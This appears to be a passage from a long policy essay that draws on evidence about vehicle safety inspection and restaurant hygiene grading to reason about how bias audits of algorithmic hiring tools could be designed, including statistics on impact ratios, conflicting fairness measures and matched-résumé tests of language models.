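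Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues (2022) used data from every state from 1975 to 2018 in *The impact of periodic passenger vehicle safety inspection programs on roadway fatalities*. They counted all deaths in the crashes they studied, because they believe that police often fail to record mechanical faults. States with inspections had 2.8% fewer deaths per registered vehicle, with a 90% confidence interval from 0% to 5.6%. At the more usual 95% level, the interval would include no effect. CITA, an international association of inspection organisations, partly supported the research, according to its *The benefits of safety inspection in the US*.

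A small benefit is plausible because mechanical faults cause few crashes. Estimates of their share in developed countries range from 3% to 19%. If they caused 5% of crashes and inspections prevented half of those, total crashes would fall by 2.5%, which would be hard to detect in most studies.

### The same measures applied to a hiring tool

Each measure has a fairly natural equivalent for an algorithm that screens job applicants:

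| Measure | Evidence for cars | Equivalent for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certified standard | Large benefits, by NHTSA's own estimates | The vendor declares that the tool meets limits on impact ratios and errors, and a regulator tests copies later |
| Type approval | No clear advantage over self-certification | An authority tests the tool before any employer may buy it |
| Crash-test rating | Ratings predict deaths in real crashes | A testing body runs competing tools on the same applications and publishes the results for each group |
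| Recall | Modest reduction in accidents | The vendor repairs the tool for every employer that uses it |
| Periodic inspection | Small effect or none | An inspector checks each employer's cut-off and selection rates every year |

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on self-certification, so Europe's system for hiring tools is closer to the American system for cars than to the European one. The American system depends on NHTSA's ability to buy a car and crash it. A regulator can't buy a hiring tool in a shop, so it would need a legal right to a working copy.

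NIST's tests of face recognition software already resemble crash tests, because NIST runs every company's product on the same images. To test hiring tools this way, the testing body would need a set of job applications from people whose later performance at work it knew. The Volkswagen case and the seven SUVs suggest that it should keep the applications secret, replace them often and compare the test results with employers' real decisions. Otherwise vendors could tune their tools to the test, even without intending to cheat.

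A vendor that hosts its own hiring software can repair it for every customer in a day, whereas a car recall depends on owners taking their cars to a garage, and many never do. But the repair would not help people the software had already rejected. A proper recall would require employers to keep old applications, score them again with the repaired software and contact the people who should have passed, though many of the jobs would be gone by then.

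The weak evidence for yearly car inspections doesn't settle whether yearly checks of algorithms would work. Worn parts cause a small share of crashes, but an employer's cut-off could cause most of a tool's disparate impact. The Norwegian trial suggests judging such checks by whether hiring becomes fairer, since inspectors who reported only how many faults they had found and corrected could look successful without making any difference to fairness.

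### Where the comparison with cars fails

Crashes, even minor ones, are easier to notice than discriminatory scores. Since 1975 a federal database has recorded nearly every fatal crash on US public roads, with more than 100 details about the people, vehicles and circumstances, and much of the evidence above depends on it. Less serious crashes are easier to miss. Simons and colleagues assume that police reports capture every death but only about 40% of the vehicles in crashes that injure nobody.

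A regulator could build a similar database by requiring employers to report, for each tool, how many people from each group applied and how many passed. Suppose 300 employers use the same tool, and at each one 20 of 40 men and 16 of 40 women pass. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in more than a third of such comparisons, so no single employer would have reason to worry. Across all 300 employers, however, 6,000 of 12,000 men and 4,800 of 12,000 women pass, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. NHTSA finds defects in much the same way, by combining complaints from drivers who each know about only one car.

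Cars of the same model are also nearly identical, so the IIHS can crash one and publish a rating that applies to hundreds of thousands. Two employers that buy the same hiring tool may end up with different models and cut-offs, so a rating of the vendor's standard version would apply only to the version they started with. The employer is partly the manufacturer, because its choices help to create the model, and partly the driver, because it decides how to use the scores. Employers could lose the benefits of a good standard version through these choices, just as most drivers in 1983 lost the benefits of seat belts by not wearing them.

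Software can also change much faster than a car's body or brakes. A vendor might update its model every week, so a yearly audit could describe a version that no employer still uses. Modern cars receive software updates too, so type approval has had to adapt. Manufacturers in Europe must now track software versions and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved.

The vendor of a hiring tool could run a fixed set of applications through the model after every update, keep the results for inspectors and notify the regulator if any group's selection rate had changed by more than a specified amount. This would cost little because most of the work would be automated. It would detect a harmful change to the vendor's model, but not an employer's later decision to raise the cut-off.

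## What restaurant hygiene inspection does and how well it works

Many cities make restaurants post their hygiene inspection grade in the window, much as a law might make employers publish an audit. Three questions need separate evidence: whether inspection makes kitchens cleaner, whether posting the grade has any further effect, and whether two inspectors would give the same kitchen the same score.

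### How a hygiene visit works

Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced, as AlgorithmWatch wanted inspectors of data centres to do, and work through a list of violations. In Los Angeles County, they deduct points for each violation from a starting score of 100. The economists Jin and Leslie describe the county's rules in the late 1990s in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A kitchen with the first three violations would have scored 87.

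From January 1998 the inspector turned the score into a card for the window:

- A for 90 to 100
- B for 80 to 89
- C for 70 to 79
- the score itself for anything below 70

Once a year, an owner who disliked the grade could pay $161 for another inspection. The county closed a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

The details differ elsewhere. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). He explains that New York City added points for violations, so a low score was good. Fewer than 14 points earned an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. A restaurant that missed an A got a second full inspection, usually about a month later, and only that one counted towards the grade. If it missed again, it could post a "grade pending" sign until a tribunal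 heard its case.

### Whether inspection makes kitchens cleaner

Direct evidence of how well inspection works is scarce, because health departments try to inspect every restaurant and so leave no uninspected group for comparison. Researchers have mostly studied whether inspection scores correspond to contamination or illness. In Britain, where inspectors rate food businesses from 0 to 5, *As Clean as They Look?* (Fleetwood et al., 2019) linked poor scores to contamination in food samples. Ho cites one American study that found inspection scores predicted foodborne illness and another that found no significant link. In the first, the risk rose only among restaurants whose inspections were "unsatisfactory", so inspectors may be better at finding the worst kitchens than at ranking the rest.

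Even if scores are accurate, they do not show that inspection changes anything. After its first year of grading, New York's health department announced that restaurants were improving between visits, since 38% of those that first scored in the B range earned an A on re-inspection. Ho pointed out that 39% of all restaurants earned an A on their first inspection. The department could have reported much the same improvement if inspectors had assigned scores at random.

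A regulator that re-examined only the hiring tools that failed could make this mistake too. Suppose many employers use tools that give men and women the same 50% chance of advancing, and auditors test every tool on 100 men and 100 women. By chance alone, roughly one tool in nine would have an impact ratio below 0.8 for one sex or the other. If the auditors tested those tools again on new applicants, about eight in nine would pass, even though nobody had changed them. To learn whether audits make hiring fairer, the regulator would need to start auditing a randomly chosen group of employers earlier than the rest and compare the two groups.

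### The Los Angeles dispute

Most research on hygiene regimes is about grades, and the best-known study is about Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and the county voted for grade cards a month later. Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores then rose by 5.3%, that diners began to favour clean restaurants, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

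Scores could have risen because restaurants became cleaner or because inspectors became more generous. The hospital figure supported their argument that restaurants had become cleaner, since more generous scoring would not keep people out of hospital.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere. They also looked at digestive illnesses that do not come from food, such as ulcers, to check whether something else had changed in the county's hospitals. The comparison is valid if admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of the state would have followed the same trend without the cards.

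Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after the study appeared, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. In 61% of the adoption debates the researchers found, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

Ho and his colleagues had originally planned to build on the result. While designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They wondered why Los Angeles had been different, so they collected data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used admissions from 1995 to 1999. They also added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

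The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before grading began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases fell for years afterwards. Northern California saw no comparable fall because it had not had the outbreak.

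Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants. The number of reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people was nevertheless very similar in the two counties:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The researchers then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if grading had begun there in 1998. The model estimated that these imaginary grades had cut admissions by about a quarter, which was also its estimate for Los Angeles on the new data. No county in the comparison had changed its grading policy in those years.

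They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-related admissions and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When the researchers corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of grading was close to zero. Given the margin of error, grading might still have cut admissions by about 10%, but a fall of 20% no longer fits the data.

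### The reply and the answer to it

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They agreed that the fall was pronounced only when compared with central and Northern California, and was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. But they suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

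Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such spillovers would also undermine the original study, which had compared Los Angeles with its neighbours. They quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the statistical correction are "more trustworthy". They also reran the analysis from the reply with data from 1993 and 1994 added, to include the peak of the outbreak. Northern California then failed Jin and Leslie's own test for a fair comparison.

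Spillovers on this scale are also hard to believe, because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford, Connecticut, is from New York. The timing is a stronger objection. In the model, the full effect appears across the region in the first three months of 1998, but Jin and Leslie's original paper shows that most Los Angeles restaurants had no card for most of those months because no inspector had yet visited them under the new rules. Other common food-poisoning bacteria also did not become rarer in Los Angeles at that time, though they should have if kitchens were cleaner.

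The outbreak is a much better explanation. Even if something the county did had reduced illness, it might not have been the cards. According to Ho's earlier study, Los Angeles also hired 20 inspectors after the broadcast, closed restaurants at three times the previous rate, opened a complaints line and required managers to train in food safety.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, and the Seattle trial went ahead. In the design it used, places introduce a policy at different times in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness and found no evidence of any health benefit, though it could easily have missed a small one.

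New York's results are mixed. Ho found that complaints to the city's phone line, including reports of food poisoning, did not fall after grading began in 2010, and that internet searches for "food poisoning" followed the same trend as in nearby areas without grades. Both measures are crude, and his data stopped after about 18 months. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*, later found that salmonella infections fell faster in the city than in the rest of the state. That comparison assumes that the two areas would have followed the same path without grading, an assumption that failed in California.

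CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that urges local policymakers to adopt grading, still cites the old finding, crediting the Los Angeles programme with a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions.

The dispute matters for audits of hiring tools because lawmakers tend to act after a scandal, when things may already be improving for other reasons. If a city required audits just after a large vendor had withdrawn a discriminatory tool, hiring in the city would become fairer the following year even if the audits had no effect. To measure the audits' effect, researchers would need several years of selection rates from before the law, as well as rates from employers in places without one.

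### What a posted grade changes

Ho and his colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other two findings, on scores and revenue. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, compulsory posting raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% at those with a C. An average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

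An owner with that much at stake has good reason both to clean the kitchen and to argue with the inspector. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a study of New York's programme, found that restaurants complied better with the rules under grading. But researchers usually measure compliance by the inspectors' own scores. In Los Angeles, the fall in hospital admissions was supposed to show that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaning and how much from leniency.

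A published audit would probably affect revenue less than a restaurant grade does. A diner who sees a C can eat next door to avoid falling ill. A job applicant who reads that an employer's tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 can apply elsewhere, but usually needs the job more than the employer needs the application. Employers can choose between vendors, but they are not the ones harmed if a tool discriminates. New York City already makes employers publish summaries of their bias audits, but these summaries are more likely to matter to lawyers and regulators than to applicants. Publication would work best where a bad result exposes the employer to a lawsuit or an inspection.

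Publication also works differently when it is voluntary. In theory, every business with a good result should want to show it, and customers should assume the worst of any business that doesn't. In the Los Angeles County cities that let restaurants choose whether to post their cards, scores rose by 3.9%, not far short of the 5.3% under compulsory posting. This seemed at first to fit the theory, but those restaurants may have expected posting to become compulsory soon, as it did in most of these cities.

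Maricopa County, Arizona, made grades voluntary in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Many of the very best restaurants did not disclose their grades, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (AEA), so diners could not treat a missing grade as a bad sign. Similarly, if employers could decide whether to publish their audits, an applicant could not tell whether a report was missing because the tool was discriminatory or because the employer saw no point in advertising a fair one.

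### Whether inspectors agree

A grade is useful only if it would be roughly the same with a different inspector or on a different day. Ho tested this by comparing each restaurant's score with its score at the next routine inspection. The earlier score explained about a quarter of the variation in the later one in San Diego, but less than 2% in New York. A New York restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37% chance of doing so at the next initial inspection, while one in the C range had a 20% chance.

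A single restaurant's score can change greatly between inspections. Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, got 23 points at its first inspection under the grading system, 8 at the re-inspection and 41 at the start of the next round. Mamoun's Falafel, a small takeaway, went from 59 points to 5 and then to 16.

Some of this variation reflects real changes in hygiene, since kitchens have good and bad days and a poor score gives the owner a reason to clean up. But inspectors also scored differently. When the city's comptroller examined the system in 2009, the average inspection produced 25 points, with some inspectors averaging 15 and others 50, even though the city supposedly assigned them at random. Under the thresholds New York later adopted, a score of 15 would have meant a B and a score of 50 a C.

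Ho suspects that the cause is the form New York's inspectors fill in. It had 68 scored violations, compared with 48 on San Diego's, and let inspectors choose from a wider range of points for many of them. It had separate entries for rats, mice, cockroaches and flies, while San Diego's had a single entry for rodents, insects, birds and other animals. New York's inspectors also had to distinguish 30 fresh mouse droppings (six points) from 31 (seven points). Ho did not test this explanation by trying different forms, and the cities differ in other ways, such as how long each had used its scoring system.

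Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors under more rule-based standards, which seems to conflict with the evidence from restaurant inspection. The two cases are compatible if the effect of rules depends on how many choices they leave open. Precise rules reduce that number, but a form with 68 entries and several possible scores for each adds dozens of choices.

Two auditors can calculate different impact ratios for the same tool if they disagree about which figures to use. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, ten of the men withdraw before the tool scores them, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. An auditor who counts every applicant gets 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which meets the four-fifths rule, but one who leaves out the men who withdrew gets 0.4 / 0.56, or about 0.72, which does not. Before the scheme began, a regulator could give several auditors the same tool and records,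 compare their reports, and write a rule for each point on which they differed.

### What happens near a grade boundary

Consistent scores do not guarantee useful grades. Of 8,941 graded restaurants in San Diego, 8,933 had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. This happened because scores bunched at the cutoff for an A, with 703 restaurants scoring exactly 90, the minimum, and only two scoring 89.

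Inspectors' leniency probably explains San Diego's grades better than restaurants having learned, over more than 60 years of grading, to do just enough. A restaurant can hardly aim so precisely when it doesn't know what the inspector will notice. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that he usually gave a warning at 89 points instead of a B. Ho found a similar pattern in New York. Before grading, slightly more inspections ended with 14 points than with 13. After 13 became the highest score that earned an A, 3,923 inspections ended with 13 points and only 1,416 with 14. In *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, Makofske (2020) concluded that Los Angeles County inspectors under-reported violations near the grade boundaries.

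Near-universal A grades still have some use, because a diner in San Diego who saw a B would have learned something. But they cannot help anyone choose among the restaurants with an A.

Grades also changed how New York's inspectors spent their time. Before 2010, between 8% and 15% of all inspections were follow-up visits to check that restaurants with serious violations had fixed them. After grading began, that share fell below 5%, while re-inspections to settle grades took up much more of the inspectors' time. Most of those re-inspections (58%) were at restaurants that had first scored in the B range, not at the dirtiest ones, and they took time that inspectors could have spent at other restaurants. But the dirtiest kitchens may not have lost as many visits as these shares suggest, because the city was also hiring inspectors and starting new inspection rounds sooner at low-scoring restaurants.

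An algorithm audit with a pass mark of 0.8 would create the same pressures. An employer with a ratio of 0.79 would ask the auditor to reconsider who counts as an applicant or to extend the audit period by a month, and an auditor paid by the employer would find it hard to refuse. Employers just below the pass mark would have the most to gain from an appeal. If the regulator had to hear every appeal, its staff would spend their time on tools with ratios of 0.78 and have less for those with ratios of 0.5.

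Ho suggests several changes to restaurant grading. San Diego could require 95 points for an A and print on each card what share of restaurants receive each grade. Inspectors could come at truly random intervals, and health departments could adjust scores for how strict each inspector is. Cities could publish the full data, including a code for each inspector, so that outsiders can check the grades. All of these changes would suit algorithm audits, although adjusting for an auditor's strictness requires that auditor to examine many comparable tools.

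He also wants grades to show how uncertain they are. An audit could do the same by printing a plausible range beside each impact ratio. For example, if a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.1.

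## Whether discrimination can be measured well enough to inspect for it

An inspector who knows only that a tool's true impact ratio lies between about 0.6 and 1.1 cannot tell whether the tool disadvantages women. Data on more applicants would narrow the range, but would not settle which figures ought to be equal for different groups or whether the tool is predicting the right thing.

### Chance

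Suppose again that a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. To judge whether luck could explain the gap of 0.1, an inspector compares it with the standard error, which measures how far apart luck typically pushes the results of two groups that have equal chances. If n people apply from each group and the tool advances a share p of all applicants, the formula is:

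standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is 0.45, so the results are:

- 100 men and 100 women: the standard error is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.070, and the gap is 0.1 / 0.070 = 1.4 standard errors.
- 1,000 men and 1,000 women: the standard error is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) = 0.022, and the gap is about 4.5 standard errors.

By convention, researchers start to doubt that a gap is due to luck when it reaches about two standard errors. Luck alone produces a gap at least that wide about once in 20 comparisons.

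With 100 people in each group, the inspector should conclude that the data are inconclusive, which is different from clearing the tool. If the true selection rates were 50% and 40%, a sample of this size would show a gap of at least two standard errors less than a third of the time, so an inspector who passed every tool with a smaller gap would miss most tools as unequal as this one. Catching four out of five of them would take about 390 men and 390 women. For small samples, the Uniform Guidelines, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, sensibly allow enforcers to look at results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

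With 1,000 people in each group, the inspector should conclude that the gap is not due to luck and ask the employer to justify the tool. The gap still does not prove discrimination, because the men who applied may have been better qualified.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. If a tool advanced 50% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, the gap would be nearly three standard errors, but the impact ratio would be 0.996. This is why inspectors following the guidelines consider whether a small gap matters in practice as well as statistically. An inspector who compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. If a tool treats everyone equally and the inspector makes ten independent comparisons, there is a 40% chance that at least one gap will reach two standard errors.

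The rules must also specify which side loses when the evidence is unclear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies with the law, a company with few records will usually pass, so it has a reason to hand over as little as possible. The opposite presumption gives the company a reason to supply enough data to prove that the tool complies.

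Tutt's proposed standard treats a tool as noncompliant unless the data show with 95% confidence that no group falls too far behind. A tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women fails this standard, but an auditor who presumed compliance would pass it. Presuming noncompliance is reasonable for a vendor that can combine results from many customers, but harsh on an employer with 60 applicants a year.

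New York City's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, a fair tool may never meet this requirement, because a significant result can only count against the presumption.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Inspectors with unlimited data could still disagree about what a fair tool should equalise. Three common answers are:

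- Equal selection rates: the tool advances the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the tool wrongly rejects the same share of each group's suitable applicants.
- Equally accurate scores: people who pass are equally likely to do the job well, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a tool scores each one "high" or "low". In both groups, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers would do the job well. But 50 people in group A score high and only 25 in group B, perhaps because group B has had worse schooling. Group A therefore has 40 + 10 = 50 suitable applicants, and group B has 20 + 15 = 35.

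The employer advances the 50 high scorers in group A. The table shows three ways it could treat group B. When it advances more than group B's 25 high scorers, it picks the rest at random from that group's low scorers.

| | Group A | Group B, same cut-off | Group B, equal selection rate | Group B, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People advanced | 50 | 25 | 50 | 65 |
| Of these, would do the job well | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 25 (50%) | 28 (43%) |
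| Suitable people rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) | 10 of 35 (29%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

Each approach makes the two groups equal on one measure and unequal on the other two. With equal error rates, group A's impact ratio is 50 / 65 = 0.77, so the employer would fail the four-fifths rule, this time for group A.

A better tool would not remove the conflict, because the three measures are tied together:

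selection rate = share of the group who are suitable × share of suitable people advanced / share of advanced people who are suitable

For group A, the selection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.5. If a new tool achieved the same 80% figures for group B, its selection rate would be 0.35 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.35. If the groups differ in the share of suitable applicants, no tool that advances anyone suitable can make all three measures equal across the groups.

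US employment law leaves less room for disagreement, because a disparate impact case starts with selection rates. Under the same cut-off, group B's impact ratio is 25 / 50 = 0.5, so the employer would have to show that the tool is job related. It would help the employer that 80% of high scorers in both groups do the job well. The law does not require equal error rates at any step, and a lower cut-off for group B would be disparate treatment.

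The inspector also has to measure the right stage of hiring. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the workers on an Alaskan salmon cannery's production line were mostly nonwhite, while its other staff were mostly white. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the practice that caused the gap. An inspector should therefore compare the rates at which each group passes the hiring tool rather than each group's share of the company's workforce.

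Selection rates are easier to standardise than the test of whether a tool is job related. The Uniform Guidelines describe how employers can validate a selection procedure, and courts have long accepted their method, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines as planned, courts may still follow the method, but inspectors would lose the closest thing they have to a shared standard. The agency also plans to propose ending the guidelines' requirement that employers keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, which would make even selection rates harder to calculate.

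The Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading of the law would leave inspectors with much less to test. Under that reading, the tool in the table would almost certainly be lawful, and so would a much less accurate tool.

### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

An algorithm can predict its target accurately for every group and still discriminate if the developers chose the wrong target. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it predicted how much patients would cost instead of how much care they needed. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, the study estimated that a closer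 measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose a white patient and a Black patient both have diabetes and heart failure. The white patient's care will cost $12,000 next year, and the Black patient's will cost $9,000 because she sees doctors less often. If the algorithm predicts both costs correctly and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000, only the white patient gets it. An inspector who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong.

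The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different outcome, how ill the patients were. Employers seldom have such a good alternative. If a company trains a tool on managers' ratings and the managers underrate women, comparing the scores with the ratings will only show that the tool has learned the managers' opinions. An inspector could ask for another outcome, such as sales, and check whether women sell more than men with the same score. But sales figures may also be unfair to women if managers give men the best customers.

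Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to name each measure that a system uses as a stand-in for its real goal and explain why it represents that goal. This would expose a bad choice to criticism, but two inspectors could still disagree about whether sales or customer satisfaction better represents a good salesperson. A regulator could make their verdicts more consistent by listing acceptable measures for common jobs, though it would sometimes impose a poor measure.

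### What each kind of access can prove

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model, and the finished model. The first three can raise suspicions but cannot prove how a tool behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developers' other choices.

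Training data might show, for example, that very few of the past employees in it were women. The training procedure shows what the developers set the system to optimize. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes, and the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the procedure might have made Facebook justify or drop this weighting. The design shows how the parts fit together, such as whether a hiring system sorts applicants by occupation before it scores them.

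Auditors can see what a tool does only by testing the finished model. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum have "black-box" access, which lets them submit any application they like and see the result. They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The vendor can keep its code and data secret, and the auditor can run the same test on different vendors' tools. Software is also easier to test this way than people, since recruiters who knew they were being audited could hide their preferences.

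The evidence an inspector needs depends on the legal question. Black-box access is enough to show that a tool treats people differently if its score changes when only the applicant's name changes. To measure disparate impact, the inspector also needs data on the real applicants, because the same tool can have different selection rates in different applicant pools. Cen and Alur doubt that measuring disparate impact requires deeper access to the model. But to show that the scores predict good work, the inspector needs records of how people performed after they were hired, and to show intent, the inspector usually needs documents and interviews. Black-box results may also be of little help to the company in repairing a fault. Whatever access inspectors have, the system they examine may differ from the one in use.

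### Tests that change only the applicant's group

In a matched-application test, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a detail that signals the applicant's group, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

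Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to eight language models. They used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, from the 801 people who had supplied both a résumé and a video interview. For each person, they made eight versions of the résumé and interview transcript, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three large Texas universities. The models then rated each version from 1 to 5.

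The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. In further tests on one model, GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, added a reminder to follow discrimination law, or replaced the name of the Texas district with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

The same study shows that ordinary selection rates reveal less than matched applications do. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications and counted only a 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When they also counted a 4, white applicants passed more often. With 801 applicants, the estimates were too imprecise to establish either gap, and differences in qualifications could have explained both. Matched applications rule out that explanation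 because the qualifications are identical.

Paired tests can also detect very small differences. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave both profiles the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. Only the profile with the white name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name did in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points, or nearly 14 standard errors. But if the model called back about half of all applicants, the impact ratio would be about 0.96, and the four-fifths rule would not flag it because it is above 0.8.

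In that study, no model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Some showed no clear gap, and others favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points. The 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favoured white ones. The two studies used different versions of the model, jobs and application materials, and any of these could explain the conflict. An inspector therefore cannot rely on a published test of a model to judge an employer that uses it, and should test the employer's version with the employer's instructions and job advertisements. Researchers have tried to get closer to these conditions, for instance by adding company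 names, job locations and descriptions of company culture to their tests (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025).

A tool can pass a name test and still discriminate. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. Changing a name would not affect the scores, but the tool could still penalise a group through other details. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and software could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar research on nine models, in which anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' demographic groups.

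A tool can also fail a name test because it is erratic. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models rank applicants and summarise their résumés. The rankings were highly sensitive to changes that signalled race or sex, but changes unrelated to either could move them about as much. An inspector should therefore include some unrelated changes for comparison. If reformatting a résumé moves applicants in the ranking as much as changing the name does, the tool is unreliable, but the name test has not shown that the tool favours one race.

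The result of a test can also depend on how it signals a user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test three models on questions about health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit statement or earlier conversations, and also tested prompts written in African American English. Different lists of names gave almost identical results, but different kinds of signal did not. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and white users under others. The study did not cover hiring, but inspectors who each chose their own signal might well reach opposite verdicts on a hiring tool. A regulator could prevent this by requiring several kinds of signal and publishing the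 result for each.

Most of these tests deal with race and sex. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also tested age, using graduation year to signal it. They asked ten freely available models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. All ten were less likely to choose an applicant over 45 than one under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The final stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, had made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants. The test used short profiles instead of full résumés, so the gaps could be different in real use.

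Bone and colleagues also counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. By this measure, 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones were excluded. Across all applicants, the final stages of training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree more about who was qualified.

Inspecting one employer at a time would miss this kind of exclusion. Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of older applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, an older applicant who applies to all ten has less than a 1% chance of being rejected everywhere. If all ten use models that give identical answers, that chance is 60%. Each employer's selection rate is the same in both cases. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run a standard audit at many companies and measure how closely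 their biases match, which no single employer could do from its own records.

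## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

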